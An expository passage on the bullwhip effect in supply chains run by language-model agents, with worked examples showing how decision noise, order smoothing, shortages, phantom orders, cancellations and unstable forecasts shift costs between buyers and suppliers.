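The variance of the path averages is the demand-driven part, which would remain if the agent always placed its average order for each demand path. The average variance within a path is the decision-driven part, which exists even though demand is fixed. Long and colleagues call the growth of this part along the chain the "decision bullwhip".

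The following invented example has two equally likely demand paths and four runs on each, and shows the orders in one particular week.

| Demand path | Run | Retailer's order | Wholesaler's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Low | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Low | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Low | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| High | 1 | 13 | 17 |
| High | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| High | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| High | 4 | 11 | 17 |

The retailer orders 8 cases on average on the low path and 12 on the high path. Each average is 2 cases from the overall mean of 10, so the demand-driven part of the variance is 4. On both paths, every order is 1 case from its path average, so the decision-driven part is 1 and the total variance is 5.

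The wholesaler's average orders are 7 and 13, so the demand-driven part of its order variance is 9. The variance within a path is 4 on the low path and 16 on the high path, which averages to 10 and brings the total variance to 19.

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Wholesaler / retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-driven part | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Decision-driven part | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total order variance | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |

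Only a fifth of the retailer's order variance comes from decisions, compared with more than half of the wholesaler's. Better information about customers might reduce the 9 of the wholesaler's variance that comes from other sources, but would do little about the 10 that comes from decisions.

This calculation treats the eight runs as all the possible runs. In a real test, the average of four runs still contains some of the agent's randomness, so the demand-driven part comes out too high by roughly the decision-driven part divided by the number of runs per path. An experimenter who runs each path only once can't separate the two parts.

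Long and colleagues also use a simple model to show why small inconsistencies add up. In the model, an agent follows an order-up-to policy with a target that is right on average but varies randomly each week with a variance of 1. If the target is one case too high this week, the agent orders one case too many now and one too few next week. Each week's order therefore contains two independent errors, this week's and the reversal of last week's, with a combined variance of 2. The next tier passes this variance on and adds its own errors.

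| Orders placed by | Targets that ignore recent demand | Targets that follow recent demand (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2 | 2.0 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 7.7 |
| Distributor | 6 | 24.2 |
| Factory | 8 | 71.3 |

The table shows the decision-driven variance at each tier. The right-hand column assumes the exponential smoothing rule from the previous section, under which each tier multiplies incoming variance by at least 2.87. In the left-hand column, agents have stable forecasts and barely amplify customer demand, but their own errors still accumulate along the chain and can account for most of the order variance.

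The model treats errors at different tiers and in different weeks as independent. This may be too optimistic when one language model runs all four tiers, since its copies may well make the same mistake at the same time. Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow this formula.

### Tests with Qwen-3 4B

The main experiment used Qwen-3 4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, in all four roles of the beer game. Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with the same demand path and prompts. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders were almost the same in every run, but orders varied more at the wholesaler, still more at the distributor, and most at the factory. The spread also grew over time within a tier, most visibly at the distributor.

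They present these results as box plots of orders, not as values of the two ratios. The pattern along the chain is clear, but single ratios from 30 runs would be imprecise. Even with normally distributed orders, two tiers with the same true decision variance could show a ratio between about 0.5 and 2 by chance, and the occasional extreme orders in this experiment would make the estimate less precise.

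All 30 runs of the first experiment used the same demand path, so differences in demand could not have caused the variation in orders. But the variation could have come from the models responding differently to the jump in demand. A further test removed the jump by having customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. The orders still varied between runs, again more so upstream and in later weeks.

### Why majority votes did not help

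If the spread came only from random word choice, taking the most common of several answers from the model should reduce it. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100, but neither removed the spread or the extreme orders. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They attribute this to the model's lack of a sound ordering policy. For example, it overreacts to backlogs or leaves out goods already on order. Voting selects the model's most common answer, which is correct only if the model is usually right. Suppose a wholesaler has a target of 30 cases, with 8 in stock, 18 on order and no backlog. It should order 4. A model that leaves out the goods on order will order 22. If it does this in 70 out of 100 answers, the vote will choose 22 almost every time. The average order without voting would be 16.6, so voting makes the decision more consistent but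 moves it further from the correct order of 4.

If every run made exactly the same mistake, the decision variance would be zero. The runs still differ, so some randomness must also get through the vote. One likely source is a near tie between two answers. If 55 per cent of the model's answers are 22 and 45 per cent are 4, a vote over 10 answers picks 4 about 38 per cent of the time, and a vote over 100 still does so about 16 per cent of the time. A 25-week game contains 100 ordering decisions, and each one that differs between runs changes the stock and backlog in later weeks. In Long and colleagues' model, too, any noise left after voting passes up the chain and grows.

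The voting results come from one small model, and voting could help more with a model whose usual answer is sound. Further training on costs across the chain removed most of the spread in Qwen-3 4B, which supports the view that its policy caused the spread.

### The variance an agent adds

An experimenter can measure the order variance that an agent adds by running the agent and the reference policy on the same demand paths with the same trading partners. The agent adds the difference in variance between the two sets of orders that reach the supplier. Because customer demand is identical in both sets of runs, its variance cancels out of the comparison, and the method works even when demand is constant.

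In the invented example, suppose a fixed-target rule, which passes on whatever the retailer orders, replaces the wholesaler's agent. If the retailer behaves as before and its variance is about the same from week to week, the supplier now receives orders with a variance of 5 instead of 19. The agent therefore added 14, of which 5 is demand-driven and 9 is decision-driven. The wholesaler's decision-driven variance was 10, but 1 of that came from the retailer, so attributing all 10 to the wholesaler's agent would be wrong.

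The same comparison should cover variance between weeks within each run, since the supplier has to staff for it. A human planner is harder to use as a reference, because people remember a demand path after they have seen it. With only one run per path, the experimenter can compare the planner's total variance with the agent's but can't tell how much of the planner's variance comes from inconsistency.

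### Why high variance is not yet a cost

A variance of 14 cases squared does not measure a cost in money, and it may even come from a policy that saves the chain money. Bray and Mendelson model a firm that pays for both uneven stock and uneven production, with each cost proportional to a standard deviation. When stock costs are high enough relative to production costs and demand is suitably correlated over time, the firm minimizes its costs by amplifying the variation in demand.

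The smoothing rule from the previous section shows the same trade-off. Correcting the whole gap each week gives a standard deviation of 1.00 for orders and 1.73 for inventory, measured in standard deviations of demand. Correcting a third of the gap gives 0.45 and 1.95. If order and inventory variation cost the same per unit, smoothing is cheaper, at 2.40 compared with 2.73. If inventory variation costs five times as much, smoothing is more expensive, at 10.19 compared with 9.66. Chen and Samroengraja (2004), in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, ask whether supply chains always gain from strategies that dampen the bullwhip effect. In this example, the answer depends on how much inventory variation costs relative to order variation.

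Variance alone isn't enough to calculate the cost, even when prices are known. Chen and Lee warn that the bullwhip measure may not indicate cost unless the analyst connects it to operating details such as lead times and how often firms make decisions. For example, one factory might receive orders for 8 and 12 cases in alternate weeks, while another receives orders for 8 a week for 13 weeks and then 12 a week for the next 13. Both sets of orders have a variance of 4. If each factory makes a steady 10 cases a week, the first never needs to store more than 2 extra cases, but the second has 26 extra cases after 13 weeks, unless it changes its staffing.

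## Converting order variance into capacity and inventory costs

Costs are simplest to calculate for a factory that makes goods only to order, because it keeps no finished stock and each week's workload equals that week's order. Its costs are the same whether orders switch between 8 and 12 cases every week or every 13 weeks, because in both patterns half the weeks bring an order for 8 and half bring an order for 12.

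### The manufacturer's capacity cost

Suppose a manufacturer guarantees its workers enough hours to make K units a week. This regular capacity costs u per unit whether the workers are busy or idle. Anything beyond K costs w per unit in overtime, with w greater than u. In a week when the buyer orders O units:

capacity cost = u × K + w × max(O − K, 0)

One more unit of regular capacity costs u every week and saves w in each week with overtime. The best K is the one at which the expected saving equals the cost, so that:

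probability of overtime = u / w

If overtime costs one and a half times the regular rate, the manufacturer's best plan uses overtime in two weeks out of three, because an idle unit of capacity wastes all of u, while a unit made in overtime costs only half of u extra. At double the regular rate, the best plan uses overtime in half the weeks.

A short formula for the cost itself requires orders that follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write K as μ + zσ, so that z is the distance between the average order and regular capacity, counted in standard deviations. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve at z. Then:

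average overtime = σ × (φ(z) − z × probability of overtime)

Putting this into the cost, with u/w as the probability of overtime, gives:

expected cost = u × (μ + zσ) + w × σ × φ(z) − w × σ × z × u/w = u × μ + w × φ(z) × σ

The two terms containing u × z × σ cancel. *Review of stochastic cost functions for production and inventory control* (Disney, Gaalman and Hosoda, 2012) derives this result for workers with guaranteed hours and flexible overtime. The first remaining term, u × μ, is what the manufacturer would pay if every order were average. The second is the cost of variation, which is proportional to the standard deviation, so quadrupling the variance doubles this cost.

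The cost of variation, compared with perfectly steady work, is also the sum of w − u for every unit made in overtime and u for every unit of idle capacity.

Other labour arrangements need different formulas. Some employers in Britain and northern Europe contract workers for a set number of hours per year and vary the weekly hours with the workload, while pay stays level. As Disney and colleagues describe it, cost under this system depends only on the quantity made, so uneven orders add no cost for the manufacturer as long as the yearly hours suffice. If Saturday work is paid at time and a half and Sunday work at double time, they find no exact formula for the best capacity, so an analyst has to search for it numerically.

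### The buyer's inventory cost

The buyer faces the same trade-off with safety stock. Each unit left in stock at the end of a week costs h, and each unit of backlog costs b. An extra unit of safety stock costs h in a week that ends with stock left over and saves b in a week that ends with a backlog. The best level is therefore the one at which:

probability of backlog = h / (h + b)

Let σ now be the standard deviation of inventory, counting backlog as negative stock, and let its average be zσ. The stock actually on the shelf averages zσ plus the average backlog, so:

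expected cost = h × zσ + (h + b) × average backlog

The average backlog has the same form as the average overtime above, σ × (φ(z) − z × probability of backlog). Substituting it makes the terms in h × z × σ cancel, which leaves:

expected cost = (h + b) × φ(z) × σ

Each firm's cost of variation is now a price factor multiplied by a single standard deviation. The buyer's gain G depends on how much the agent reduces the standard deviation of inventory, and the exported cost E depends on how much the agent raises the standard deviation of orders.

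### A planner and an agent compared

In this invented example, customers buy an average of 500 units a week from a wholesaler, with a standard deviation of 100, and each week's demand is independent of the last. Goods spend two full weeks in transit. The wholesaler's planner corrects half of the gap to the stock target each week (f = 0.5), and a new agent corrects all of it (f = 1). Holding a unit costs 1 a week and a unit of backlog costs 9. The manufacturer pays 4 per unit of regular capacity and 6 per unit of overtime.

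The wholesaler's optimal backlog probability is 1/10, which gives z = 1.28, φ(z) = 0.175 and a price factor of 1.755. The manufacturer's optimal overtime probability is 2/3, which gives z = −0.43, φ(z) = 0.364 and a price factor of 2.18. The standard deviations come from the smoothing formulas given earlier.

| Per week | Planner, f = 0.5 | Agent, f = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of inventory | 182.6 | 173.2 | −9.4 |
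| Safety stock | 234 | 222 | −12 |
| **Wholesaler's inventory cost** | **320** | **304** | **−16** |
| Standard deviation of orders | 57.7 | 100 | +42.3 |
| Manufacturer's regular capacity | 475 | 457 | −18 |
| Average overtime, in units | 37.6 | 65.1 | +27.5 |
| Average idle capacity, in units | 12.7 | 22.0 | +9.3 |
| **Manufacturer's cost of variation** | **126** | **218** | **+92** |
| **Both firms** | **446** | **522** | **+76** |

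The wholesaler can truthfully report a gain of 16 a week, or 5 per cent of its inventory cost. But the agent adds 92 a week to the manufacturer's costs, for a net loss of 76 a week. The manufacturer also pays 2,000 a week to make the average order in regular time, which is the same in both columns.

The result is lopsided because the agent can do little about the wholesaler's inventory variance. Under the planner, nine-tenths of that variance comes from demand during the lead time, before any new order can arrive. But the order variance depends entirely on the rule, and it triples.

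The manufacturer loses 92 if it responds by cutting regular capacity from 475 to 457 units and relying more on overtime, and 96 if it keeps the capacity that suited the planner. The two firms' joint cost is lowest, at just under 440, when the wholesaler corrects about 35 per cent of the gap, which neither rule does. If that were the reference policy, the exported cost would be larger than 92.

The same price factor converts a measured rise in variance into a cost. In the earlier example with two demand paths, the wholesaler's agent raised the variance of orders from 5 to 19, and so the standard deviation from 2.24 to 4.36 cases. At these prices, the supplier would lose about 4.6 a week if the orders were roughly normally distributed.

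The normal distribution is only an approximation, and it may fit poorly if a language model occasionally places an extreme order. It can be somewhat wrong even for regular orders. For example, orders that alternate weekly between 400 and 600 units have a standard deviation of 100. With the best K, they cost the manufacturer exactly 200 more than steady work would, but the formula gives 218. An analyst with a record of orders can avoid this problem by applying the first equation to each week and trying different values of K.

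### When the same agent benefits the chain

The agent saves the wholesaler 16.4 a week and adds 42.3 units to the standard deviation of orders. The chain therefore gains only if the manufacturer's price factor, w × φ(z), is below 16.4 / 42.3, or about 0.39. In the example the factor is 2.18, so the chain loses. For the chain to gain with regular capacity still at 4, overtime would have to cost less than about 4.18, a premium of under 5 per cent. If both prices fell by the same proportion, that fall would have to be more than four-fifths.

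Disney and colleagues note that some companies use overtime without paying a premium for it. The manufacturer then has no reason to keep capacity that might stand idle, so variation in orders costs it nothing and the wholesaler's gain of 16 is a net gain to the whole chain. If overtime instead costs double the regular rate, the exported cost rises from 92 to 135.

The exported cost can also fall below the wholesaler's gain if the manufacturer has other customers, which the example has so far assumed it does not. Suppose the same workers also serve other buyers, whose combined orders are independent of the wholesaler's and have a standard deviation of 200. Total orders then have a standard deviation of 208 under the planner and 224 under the agent, and the exported cost falls from 92 to 34. It is smaller than the wholesaler's gain if the standard deviation of the other buyers' combined orders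 is above about 435.

A small customer of a large factory may do little harm with erratic orders, unless many buyers use the same agent and their orders bunch together.

### The cost of planning more often

An agent can change how often a company orders as well as how much. Many companies still plan at long intervals. *Staggered Deliveries in Production and Inventory Control* (Hedenstierna, 2016) cites a survey of 292 Swedish companies. Among those that reviewed stock at fixed intervals, 21 per cent planned daily, 37 per cent weekly and 42 per cent fortnightly or less often. Software can plan every day at almost no clerical cost, and short planning cycles have a good reputation. General Motors went from planning every three months to every ten days in 1924, and by the end of the decade its inventory turnover had risen from about 2 to 7.5 times a year, though it had made other changes too.

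Hedenstierna and Disney (2018), in *Avoiding the capacity cost trap*, show how planning more often can backfire. Suppose a company fixes its production five working days at a time, and each plan corrects the whole gap in stock. Busy and quiet days partly cancel out between plans. The whole correction goes into the first day's order, so the other four don't vary. The first order has five times the variance of daily demand, so its standard deviation is √5, or 2.24, times that of demand. Averaged over the five days, the standard deviation of orders is only 0.45 times that of demand.

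If the company switches to daily plans, every day's order varies as much as daily demand, and the average rises from 0.45 to 1. The cost of variation in capacity is then 2.24 times as high, although the company still corrects the whole gap each time, because the long cycle had been smoothing production, perhaps unintentionally. Hedenstierna and Disney call this the capacity cost trap.

Their remedy is to introduce order smoothing before shortening the cycle. The table applies their formulas to one of their examples. Demand averages 10 units a day with a standard deviation of 1, and production takes five days. Holding a unit costs 1 per day, and backlogging one costs 9. Capacity costs 40 per unit in regular time and 60 in overtime. The table shows daily costs, excluding the 400 that the average order costs in regular time.

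| Plan | Inventory cost | Cost of variation in capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five days, correcting the whole gap | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| Every day, correcting the whole gap | 4.3 | 21.8 | 26.1 |
| Every five days, correcting 22 per cent of the gap | 7.0 | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| Every day, correcting 6 per cent of the gap | 6.5 | 3.8 | 10.3 |

A company that starts in the first row and shortens its cycle ends up worse off, in the second row. If it smooths its orders first, its cost drops to 10.4, and switching to daily planning then lowers it slightly more. Hedenstierna and Disney prove that daily planning with the right amount of smoothing never costs more than a longer cycle, if planning itself is free.

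At these prices, a company that always corrects the whole gap does best with a 23-day cycle. If holding and backlog cost ten times as much, the best cycle shortens to four days. Spreading each correction evenly over the days of the plan doesn't help, because the company works the same total overtime at the same hourly cost and stock takes longer to recover.

In this model, one company pays for both stock and capacity, so it has an incentive to smooth its orders before moving to daily plans. The incentives change if a buyer holds the stock and a supplier provides the capacity. Moving to daily plans saves the buyer 0.6 a day and costs the supplier 12.1. Smoothing first would raise the buyer's cost from 4.9 to 7.0. An agent scored only on the buyer's inventory cost would therefore favour daily plans without smoothing.

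The trap depends on how the supplier pays for labour. In the model, a manufacturer can extend a shift by exactly the minutes it needs, but some companies must pay for a whole extra shift to make one more unit. The formulas also assume that demand is independent from day to day.

### Erratic orders and longer lead times

So far the manufacturer has always delivered on time, whatever the buyer ordered. This is possible only if it can buy as much overtime as it needs. A factory with fixed capacity has to let large orders wait, and the buyer then gets its goods late.

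Boute, Disney and colleagues (2006), in *An integrated production and inventory model to dampen upstream demand variability*, modelled this case with one retailer and one manufacturer. The retailer orders every day, and the manufacturer fills the orders first come, first served, making one unit at a time. Customers buy between 1 and 20 units a day, averaging 10.5. The factory works ten hours a day and takes 48 minutes on average to make a unit, so it is busy for 84 per cent of its working hours. A large order takes longer to make and delays the orders behind it.

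The table compares a retailer that corrects the whole gap with one that corrects 40 per cent of it, for three patterns of customer demand. The safety stock is the stock the retailer needs to supply 98 per cent of demand straight from the shelf.

| Variance of demand | Variance of orders, f = 1 / f = 0.4 | Average lead time in days, f = 1 / f = 0.4 | Safety stock, f = 1 / f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
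| 12.0 | 12.0 / 3.0 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 20.0 / 19.7 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 / 8.3 | 1.02 / 0.78 | 40.5 / 40.1 |
| 56.6 | 56.6 / 14.1 | 1.46 / 1.09 | 65.7 / 64.7 |

With lead times held fixed, smoothing always requires the buyer to hold extra stock. Here it reduces order variance by three-quarters, and the retailer needs 1 to 2 per cent less stock than before because shorter and more regular lead times more than offset the slower corrections. With heavy smoothing, however, the retailer needs more stock than before. Safety stock starts to rise steeply once the retailer corrects less than about half of the gap.

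Boute and colleagues also repeated the calculation with lead times that varied randomly and independently of order size. For the first demand pattern, this gave a safety stock of 7.7 units without smoothing and 8.5 with it, while the true figures are 20.0 and 19.7. A simulator that draws lead times this way would badly understate the stock the retailer needs, and an agent trained in it would learn that smoothing increases safety stock when it actually reduces it slightly.

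The manufacturer's capacity determines how much of the cost returns to the buyer. In *Designing replenishment rules in a two-echelon supply chain*, Boute, Disney and colleagues compared two strategies for a manufacturer that receives orders averaging 30.5 units a day. Under one of them, flexible capacity, the manufacturer makes every order within a day and pays for overtime when necessary. Erratic orders then raise only the manufacturer's costs, so the retailer has no reason to smooth them. The joint cost is lowest when the retailer corrects 60 per cent of the gap, or 40 per cent if capacity and overtime both cost twice as much.

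With capacity fixed at 32.5 units a day, the manufacturer pays 67 a day however much orders vary. The retailer bears the whole cost of the variation, through longer lead times and more stock. Its safety stock is lowest when it corrects about 70 per cent of the gap, so a purely selfish retailer would smooth its orders somewhat. In this case the agent exports no cost, and the buyer's local metric captures the full effect.

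Real manufacturers probably fall between the two, using overtime for some orders and making others wait. A manufacturer with fixed capacity may also serve several buyers from one queue. An erratic buyer would then bear only part of the delay it caused, and the other buyers would need extra stock to cover the rest. The model leaves out this cost to other buyers because it has only one retailer.

In an example from the same study, a benefit passes in the other direction, from the manufacturer to the retailer. Raising the fixed capacity from 32.5 to 33 units costs the manufacturer 1 more a day and saves the retailer more than 1 in inventory cost. The change would lower the chain's total cost, but a manufacturer considering only its own costs would not make it.

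### When steadier orders raise the cost of the chain

In all these models, some smoothing reduces the joint cost unless capacity is very cheap. Chen and Samroengraja give a counterexample in which the policy with steadier orders often costs the chain more. In their model, one factory supplies between 2 and 16 identical retailers and can make at most 50 units per period. Each retailer order carries a fixed charge of 25 or 100, and customers wait when a retailer is out of stock.

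They compared two common ordering policies for firms that pay a fixed charge on each delivery. Under the staggered policy, each retailer orders up to a target level on fixed days, which are spread out across retailers to keep the factory's workload even. Under the batch policy, each retailer checks its stock every period and orders one or more fixed-size batches whenever its inventory position has fallen to a trigger level. For both policies, they searched for the order intervals, batch sizes and stock levels that minimized the whole chain's cost, so neither policy represents a buyer minimizing only its own cost.

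The comparison covered 160 examples with different numbers of retailers, lead times, costs and factory utilisation. The batch policy never gave steadier orders than the staggered one, and in the most extreme example its order variance was more than 25 times as high. Even so, the batch policy had the lower system cost in 45 per cent of the examples, and on average it cost about 1 per cent more.

The main advantage of the batch policy is that retailers can respond at once. A retailer that may order only every eighth period and has an unexpected rush in the second must wait six more periods to reorder. Under the batch policy, it can order in the next period. A higher fixed charge lengthens the best interval between ordering days, which makes this flexibility more valuable.

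Chen and Samroengraja found four other conditions that favour the batch policy, and they offer their explanations as tentative:

- **A long production lead time.** The factory has to plan for total orders over many periods, and high and low orders partly cancel out within that time.
- **A high backlog cost.** Retailers then keep more safety stock anyway, so delays at the factory do less harm.
- **Many retailers.** Their separate orders partly cancel out at the factory, as in the example with other customers above.
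- **Very low or very high utilisation.** A factory with plenty of spare capacity can simply make what retailers order, and one that is almost full produces at its limit all the time. Uneven orders do the most harm between these extremes.

The result depends heavily on which factory costs the model includes. The model has a capacity limit, which gives steadier orders a bigger advantage than they had in an earlier model without one, but it has no charge for overtime or idle workers. Erratic orders cost the factory only through extra finished stock and late shipments, so the price factor from the worked example, w × φ(z), doesn't appear. Adding a realistic overtime premium would probably make the staggered policy the better choice more often.

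The comparison also excludes any savings the staggered policy could gain from better information. In further tests, Chen and Samroengraja let the factory use retailers' sales data to prepare for their next orders, which reduced the staggered system's cost by 0.9 per cent on average. When the factory also gave priority to the retailer whose turn it was to order, the average saving was 2.3 per cent. That is more than the average cost difference between the two policies, although the batch policy might also benefit from sales data.

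A company that replaced fixed ordering days with an agent that orders whenever stock runs low could therefore multiply the variance in the orders its supplier receives and still reduce the supply chain's total cost. This is most plausible where deliveries are expensive, failing to meet customer demand is expensive, and the supplier has many other buyers. If the supplier pays for guaranteed hours and overtime, determining whether the total cost falls requires including the supplier's capacity cost.

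## Costs passed on through shortages, cancellations and payment terms

The capacity costs in the previous section all came from uneven orders. An agent that places steady orders can still raise other firms' costs, so checking order variance would miss some of the costs it shifts onto them. The table lists five ways this can happen.

| What the agent does | What improves for its owner | Who pays | Which record shows it |
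|---|---|---|---|
| Holds too little stock and ships short | Holding cost | Customers, who wait or lose sales | Customers' original orders, set against deliveries |
| Orders more than it needs in a shortage | Its own supply | Rival buyers, then the supplier | Orders the buyer later cancelled |
| Cancels or postpones orders | Surplus stock or equipment | The supplier | A dated log of every change to each order |
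| Keeps revising its order forecasts | Its own flexibility | The supplier | Saved copies of every forecast |
| Negotiates later payment | Cash | The supplier | Payment terms before and after, and the supplier's cost of borrowing |

### Thin stock and lost sales

Suppose a distributor supplies one shop. Each week, the shop has an 80 per cent chance of ordering 10 cases and a 20 per cent chance of ordering 15. The distributor restocks to a fixed target before each week begins, and every case left at the end of the week costs it 1. Shoppers don't wait, so each case the distributor fails to deliver is a lost sale, which costs the distributor a margin of 2 and the shop a margin of 6. A human planner set the target at 15 cases, and a new agent lowers it to 10.

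| Average per week | Planner, target 15 | Agent, target 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases left over | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Cases short | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Distributor's holding cost | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Distributor's lost margin | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Shop's lost margin | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| **Both firms** | **4** | **8** | **+4** |

The distributor gains 2 a week and the shop loses 6. The distributor's orders also become steadier. Under the planner they switched between 10 and 15 cases, with a variance of 4, and under the agent they are always 10. Someone who measured only the bullwhip ratio, which drops from 1 to 0, would see an excellent result and miss the shop's loss.

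The five extra cases cost 4 a week to hold and prevent the loss of one case a week on average, so holding them is worthwhile only if a lost case costs more than 4. A lost case costs the distributor 2 and the two firms combined 8. A shortage charge can therefore match the distributor's loss exactly and still be too low for the chain. If the score left out shortages altogether, the agent would do best by holding no stock.

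The shop's loss may be smaller than it looks, because some shoppers will buy another brand. If the shop loses less than 2 per missing case after counting those sales, the agent saves the two firms money overall.

A low backlog charge has a similar effect when customers do wait. The wholesaler in the previous section paid 1 a week to hold a unit and 9 for each unit of backlog. Suppose 9 is the full weekly cost of a late unit to the wholesaler and its customers, but the charge in the agent's score is only 2. If the standard deviation of inventory is 173.2 units, the best targets for the two charges are as follows.

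| Per week | Target suited to a charge of 9 | Target suited to a charge of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stock | 222 | 75 |
| Average stock on the shelf | 230 | 113 |
| Average backlog | 8 | 38 |
| **Cost with backlog charged at 2** | **247** | **189** |
| **Cost with backlog charged at 9** | **304** | **456** |

The agent cuts costs by 23 per cent by its own score, but costs rise by half at the full charge. The supplier notices nothing after the first reduction, because the wholesaler's orders equal demand again once the target has been lowered.

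Experiments commonly charge twice as much for backlog as for holding stock, since that is the usual ratio in the beer game. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, used this ratio in a beer game with language-model agents, charging €1 for holding and €2 for backlog. They also told the agents to keep a service level of at least 95 per cent. At those charges, the cheapest policy avoids a backlog in only two weeks out of three. If service means the share of weeks without a backlog, the backlog charge would have to be €19 to justify a 95 per cent level. The game recorded how much of its demand each tier filled separately from cost, so a shortage would be visible even though the score hardly penalised it.

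In the distributor's case, that measure falls from 100 per cent to 91 per cent, or 10 cases out of an average order of 11. Calculating it requires the shop's original orders, because the distributor's shipments show 10 cases every week and the shop's tills record only what shoppers bought. If the shop gives up and orders 10 every week, the order record will no longer show the loss either.

### Inflated orders when goods are scarce

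Inflating orders to get a larger share of rationed goods is one of the four causes of the bullwhip effect, and it also leaves less for other buyers. Suppose two wholesalers each need 50 units, and an agent places the orders for one of them. Their supplier has only 60 units and divides them in proportion to orders.

| Agent's order | Rival's order | Agent receives | Rival receives |
|---|---|---|---|
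| 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 250 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 250 | 250 | 30 | 30 |

The agent gets everything it needs by ordering 250 units, and the rival's shortage doubles from 20 units to 40. The total shortage is 40 in every row, so the cost has so far only moved from one buyer to the other. If the rival copies the tactic, each buyer gets 30 units again, but the supplier now has orders for 500 units when the buyers need only 100. New costs arise if the supplier believes those orders and buys materials or adds capacity.

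Over-ordering works only if the agent can cancel the surplus cheaply. Lee and colleagues called these inflated requests phantom orders. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) collects several press reports of them. Motorola's customers over-ordered mobile phones for Christmas 1994 because they feared a shortage. Computer manufacturers suspected their distributors of over-ordering too, and often produced only a fraction of the forecast quantity. Such distrust can also hurt honest buyers. Boeing's suppliers doubted its forecast of strong growth in 1997 and couldn't fill its orders, although their caution proved justified a year later, during the Asian financial crisis.

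These cases all involve human buyers. A software agent scored on its own company's supply would have the same incentive to inflate orders, and it could easily place and withdraw large orders with many suppliers at once. Inflated orders raise order variance, but the increase appears only in records that include cancelled orders.

### Cancelled and postponed orders

Cohen and colleagues also estimated how one supplier weighed the costs of changed orders. They studied a major chip manufacturer and one of the largest makers of the equipment it used. The chip manufacturer used an online system to place "soft orders", which were forecasts with a requested delivery date and no commitment to buy. Building a machine usually took three to five months, but customers wanted delivery within three months, so the supplier often had to start building before it had a firm order.

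The researchers followed 143 soft orders over 18 months from January 1999. The buyer cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. Forecasting too few machines could have stopped production at a chip plant, whereas forecasting too many cost the buyer nothing directly.

In their model, the supplier chooses when to start work on each order. If p is the probability of cancellation, then:

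expected cost = p × c × months of work before cancellation + (1 − p) × (h × months early + g × months late)

Here c is the supplier's monthly cost of working on an order that the buyer later cancels, h is its monthly cost of holding a finished machine, and g is its monthly cost of being late. Starting earlier reduces the risk of delay but increases the cancellation and holding costs.

Cohen and colleagues inferred the supplier's costs from its behaviour, whereas such a model is usually given known costs and used to calculate the best start date. They assumed that the supplier was already choosing the best dates and used maximum likelihood estimation to find the costs that made its observed behaviour most likely. The supplier had kept no record of start dates, so they worked from finishing dates and estimated how long production took from the type of machine, its destination, changes to the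 requested date and the half-year of production. The method gives only relative costs, so they fixed the cost of delay at 1.

| Supplier's monthly cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Being late | 1 (fixed) |
| Working on an order that the buyer later cancels | 2.1 |
| Holding a finished machine | 3.0 |

With these estimates, h / (h + g) is 0.75, so even a supplier that faced no cancellations would accept being late on three orders out of four. This is the previous section's rule for the best probability of backlog, applied to time instead of stock. Cancellations make the supplier wait even longer, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the supplier largely ignored the early forecasts.

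The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the supplier was rational. If it started late because of poor planning, the model would wrongly estimate that delay cost it little. The predicted finishing dates explained 40 per cent of the variation in the actual ones, and the data cover a single pair of firms. The figures are also not in units of money, and converting them requires knowing the monetary value of at least one of the three costs.

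Part of the cost that the buyer shifted probably came back to it. A late machine can leave a chip plant idle, which costs far more than storing a finished machine. In the model's simulations, doubling the supplier's cost of delay shortened the average delay by 0.15 months, from a little under 0.4 months. Halving the supplier's holding and cancellation costs at once had about the same effect.

The buyer's purchasing process did not show this link. Each chip plant had its own forecasts and objectives, and no single plant bore the full damage that a cancellation did to the company's reputation. An agent ordering for one plant could therefore shift costs onto the company's other plants, because the supplier would start work on their machines later too. A separate log of each plant's soft orders, changes and cancellations would show which plant was responsible.

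### Forecasts that keep changing

Every week, many suppliers receive a firm order to deliver now and a forecast of future orders. They use the forecast to buy materials and schedule labour. *Revisiting Rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2017) gives a real company's messages to its supplier over three weeks.

| Message sent in | For week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
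| Week 1 | 2,160 | 4,860 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 | 0 |
| Week 2 | 5,940 | 7,020 | 8,100 | 7,560 | 4,860 | 7,020 |
| Week 3 | 5,400 (firm) | 5,940 | 8,100 | 7,560 | 4,860 | 7,020 |

The total for these six weeks rose by 29 per cent between the first message and the second. The quantity for week 3 almost tripled with one week's notice, then fell again when the order became firm. Planners call this instability "nervousness". An increase at short notice forces the supplier to speed up production or delivery, and a decrease leaves it with surplus stock.

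Li and Disney measure it by comparing each forecast with the order that eventually follows. They take the variance of the forecast error one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on, and give the near future more weight:

nervousness = sum over j of w × (1 − w)^(j − 1) × variance of the error j periods ahead

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A high value suits a supplier that can adapt quickly and needs only next week's forecast to be right.

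Order smoothing makes forecasts more reliable. A buyer that smooths its orders spreads its response to a busy week over several of them, so the later ones are predictable when it places the first. The buyer could tell the supplier about those later orders or could simply forecast its average demand.

The table compares the two kinds of forecast using Li and Disney's formulas for independent demand, with w = 0.5. Nervousness is in multiples of the variance of demand, and f is again the share of the gap that the buyer corrects each period.

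| f | Buyer forecasts average demand | Buyer announces planned corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

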